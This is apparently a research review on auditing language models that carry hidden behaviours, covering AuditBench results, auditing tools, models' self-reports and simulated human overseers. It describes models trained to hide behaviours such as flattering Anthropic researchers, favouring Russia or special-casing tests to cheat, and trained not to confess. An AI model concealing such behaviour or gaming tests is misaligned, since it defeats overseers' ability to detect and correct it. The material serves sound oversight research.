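Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, created 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team trained some models on conversations that showed the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

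The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than today's best models. It could chat with the model under investigation and usually had one extra tool. After each audit it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if another AI model judged any of them right. The researchers ran 16 audits per model with each of 13 set-ups.

Three of the tools get a model to write something other than an ordinary reply. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the reply and the model continues. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. With text completion, the model continues plain text outside any conversation. In the "scaffolded" versions, another AI model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and gives the auditor the results.

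| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The tools' results differed greatly between models, which these averages don't show. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in over 80% of audits of models trained on documents, perhaps because continuing plain text resembles that training. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A company doesn't know which of these models its own would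 resemble, so it can't choose a tool by its average alone.

The scoring also doesn't account for false alarms. Every model had a hidden behaviour, and an auditor lost no points for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right, although a company would have to investigate all ten.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool's output without a full audit. In one test, an AI model saw only the output and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another, a model that already knew the behaviour judged whether the output was strong evidence of it. Tools that did well in such tests often failed to help the auditor. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and propose three causes.

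Auditors under-use good tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the auditor never used it. Auditors with prefilling often made the model begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolding removes much of this problem, but it also gives the auditor many more samples, so it is unclear how much of the gain in success rate came from making the auditor use the tool.

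Noisy tools distract auditors from better strategies. Auditors that read summaries of test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as auditors with chat alone. They found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Altering models to make them more honest worked worse, because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the auditor investigated those faults.

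Recognizing evidence for a known answer is also easier than forming the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. A tool picked up signs of competitive programming in the model's internal activity, but auditors responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Someone who already knew about the cheating would see what the signs meant, and so could overestimate how much the tool helps auditors. Designers of aids for people can make the same mistake, because they know where they planted the error and easily see that the aid points to it.

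### Use and influence in the logs

Tool use is much easier to measure with an AI overseer than with a person, because software records every tool call and researchers don't need eye-trackers or questionnaires. They can also rerun the same case without the tool, because the AI doesn't remember the first attempt. With chat alone, an AI auditor discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. With a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into labelled features, it did so in 8 of 16. With each of three other tools, it did so in 14 or 15, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

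Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that faulty training data had taught some of their models to invent replies from the user. They corrected the data, retrained the models and reran all the experiments with AI auditors. Human auditors could not have repeated the work because they would already have known the answers.

A log can also show at which step tool use fails. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) distinguishes agents that never investigate a tool, agents that investigate it but get no usable evidence, and agents that have the evidence but don't apply it. Suppose an auditor calls a tool in 40 of 100 audits, gets usable evidence in 20 and names the right behaviour in 15 of those. The failure rates at the three steps are 60%, 50% and 25%. The team should probably start by getting the auditor to call the tool more often, since a better tool wouldn't help in the 60 audits where the auditor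 didn't call it.

Even a complete log doesn't prove that the evidence mattered, because the auditor might have reached the same answer without it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested this by withholding decisive evidence from agents, and found that they sometimes acted anyway. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, by Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), an agent made 6,382 tool calls while working out what parts of several language models do. It did about as well as a system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in a single step. On at least one task, the agent's underlying model showed signs of having memorized the published answer.

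Evidence can also change an AI system's judgment without improving it. *Would this change your answer?* had an AI predictor read a conversation with another model and estimate whether an edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. In one case, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. Three tools that describe a model's internal activity changed some of the predictor's answers, but the helpful and harmful changes cancelled out. Predictors from three AI companies gave the same overall result, so one weak predictor doesn't explain it. One likely reason is that the tools' descriptions mentioned relevant ideas but hardly ever stated what caused what.

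### Models' accounts of their own decisions

A team could also ask the AI auditor which tools it relied on. The answer's reliability depends partly on how accurately models can report the reasons for their choices. Researchers can test this more strictly in models than in people because they can set a model's reasons in advance.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was buying a condo, and five random weights determined how much he cared about features such as ceiling height. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights. The researchers used 5,000 new choices to infer the weights the models had learned, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each feature.

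| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The figures are correlations between the weights the trained models reported and the weights inferred from their choices. Common sense can't explain the accuracy in the first row, because the preferences were assigned at random and Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The further training used different characters from the ones in the test. It also made the models better at reporting preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

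*Worth the Weight* compares models with 436 people. Both chose between homes that differed in six attributes, then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. GPT-4o's reports were less accurate than people's, but those of three newer models (ChatGPT5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were at least as accurate. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the experiment with random weights, because a model whose preferences match those of most buyers can report them accurately by describing most buyers.

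A model can make good decisions without reporting accurately on them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with other models and tested one of them at two points in its training. At the earlier point, its choices already fitted the intended weights well (0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). At the later point, the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Two smaller models learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. Models that reported accurately used more similar parts of the network for deciding and for reporting, which might eventually give evaluators a way to check a report without knowing the right answer.

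These experiments concern stable preferences, whereas an auditor's account of a single audit is a different kind of report. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could report its weights from stored knowledge about itself without monitoring what it is doing. They also found that four models often couldn't tell whether researchers had altered their internal activity or given them an unusual prompt. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) asked eight models whether their computation had changed and found their answers largely uninformative. One model answered "no" in all 190 scored trials, including the 94 in which researchers had made a change.

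The audited model's own account can still be useful. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on that trains models to report behaviours they have learned, and it beat every other method on AuditBench. But *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that in settings where the add-on produced almost no true reports, it named wrong behaviours more than 95% of the time instead of giving no answer. An auditor would therefore need to confirm each report by testing the model's behaviour.

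A team can test an AI auditor's account of which tools it used. The team replaces one tool's output with the output from a different case, reruns the audit several times and checks whether the conclusions change. If the auditor reports that the tool was decisive but reaches the same conclusions with the wrong output, its account is wrong.

### Simulated overseers

Researchers often use AI models in place of people to test whether explanations make a system easier to predict. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (September 2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that these simulated users can predict the system well while mostly bypassing the explanations.

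The simulators predicted how a classifier would label texts, such as the profession it would assign to a short biography. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. Yet on several datasets, simulators scored above 70% with only a task description and the category names, and no examples of the classifier's behaviour. They must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's errors, perhaps because the same texts were hard for both.

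Adding explanations usually changed the simulators' scores little. In a test where the categories were dentist, physician and surgeon, one method associated the dentist category with academic words such as "professor", and another with words such as "teeth". The simulator averaged 71.2% with either method, although a person might find the second explanation much more sensible. Explanations made a clearer difference when the categories were hard to separate, such as anger and annoyance, so the simulators did make some use of them.

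Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" makes the simulator learn from the explanations, but it also creates a new problem. Poché and colleagues deliberately included an explanation that revealed only which category each label stood for, and it beat every real method. A team that relied on this ranking would have chosen an explanation with no information about how the classifier works.

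The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step. Larger models may follow explanations better, but they are also better at doing the task without the explanations. A more capable simulator therefore won't necessarily be a better substitute for a person.

Comparisons of simulated users with people's actual behaviour are also discouraging. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) used an earlier experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The table shows how often people and three simulated users relied on answers about college mathematics.

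| Wording of the answer | People | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90.1% | 5.2% | 9.9% | 94.8% |
| Moderate | 58.5% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 94.8% |
| Hesitant | 14.6% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

Phi 3.5 relied on most of the hesitant answers as well as the confident ones, so a team that tests only confident answers could mistake it for a good substitute for people. In a separate test with larger models, the best was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have been off by 4.6. These are all older open models. Newer ones may do better, but a team would have to check that before relying on them.

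Another model ranked the 15 combinations of subject and wording in nearly the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.87), but a rule that used only the average for each kind of wording did better (0.94). A simulation can therefore seem to agree well with people because it reproduces one obvious effect, even if it is wrong about the smaller differences a designer wants to measure.

### What a simulation can replace

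*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a common approach called "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that AI models reproduce some human results and then use the models in place of people. To stand in for people in a test of an oversight aid, the models need to reproduce the difference the aid makes, measured separately for faulty and sound outputs. Matching people's average accuracy isn't enough. Suppose people catch 10 of 20 errors alone and 14 with an aid. A simulated overseer that catches 19 alone can catch at most one more with the aid, so a team relying on the simulation might reject an aid that would have helped its staff.

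A simulated reviewer has to make the same mistakes that people make, so making it less accurate wouldn't necessarily be enough. A tired reviewer who trusts a green tick may miss quite different errors than a small language model would. People also differ from one another. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and concluded that the simulations were unreliable substitutes for people in tests of AI agents.

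Simulations can still predict which aid will help better than people's first impressions do. In the experiment with trivia plans, a simulated user that followed the plans identified the more helpful one somewhat more often than people did when they chose the plan they preferred. A team can also use a simulation to cheaply find broken displays or explanations that give away the answer. As in a trial with people, the team should include empty and wrong versions of the aid. If the simulated overseer does equally well with those, its score is weak evidence of whether people would benefit from the real one.

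Aids that pass the simulation still need a trial with people if people will use them. That trial should also include one or two aids that failed the simulation, so the team can learn whether the simulation is screening out aids that would have helped.
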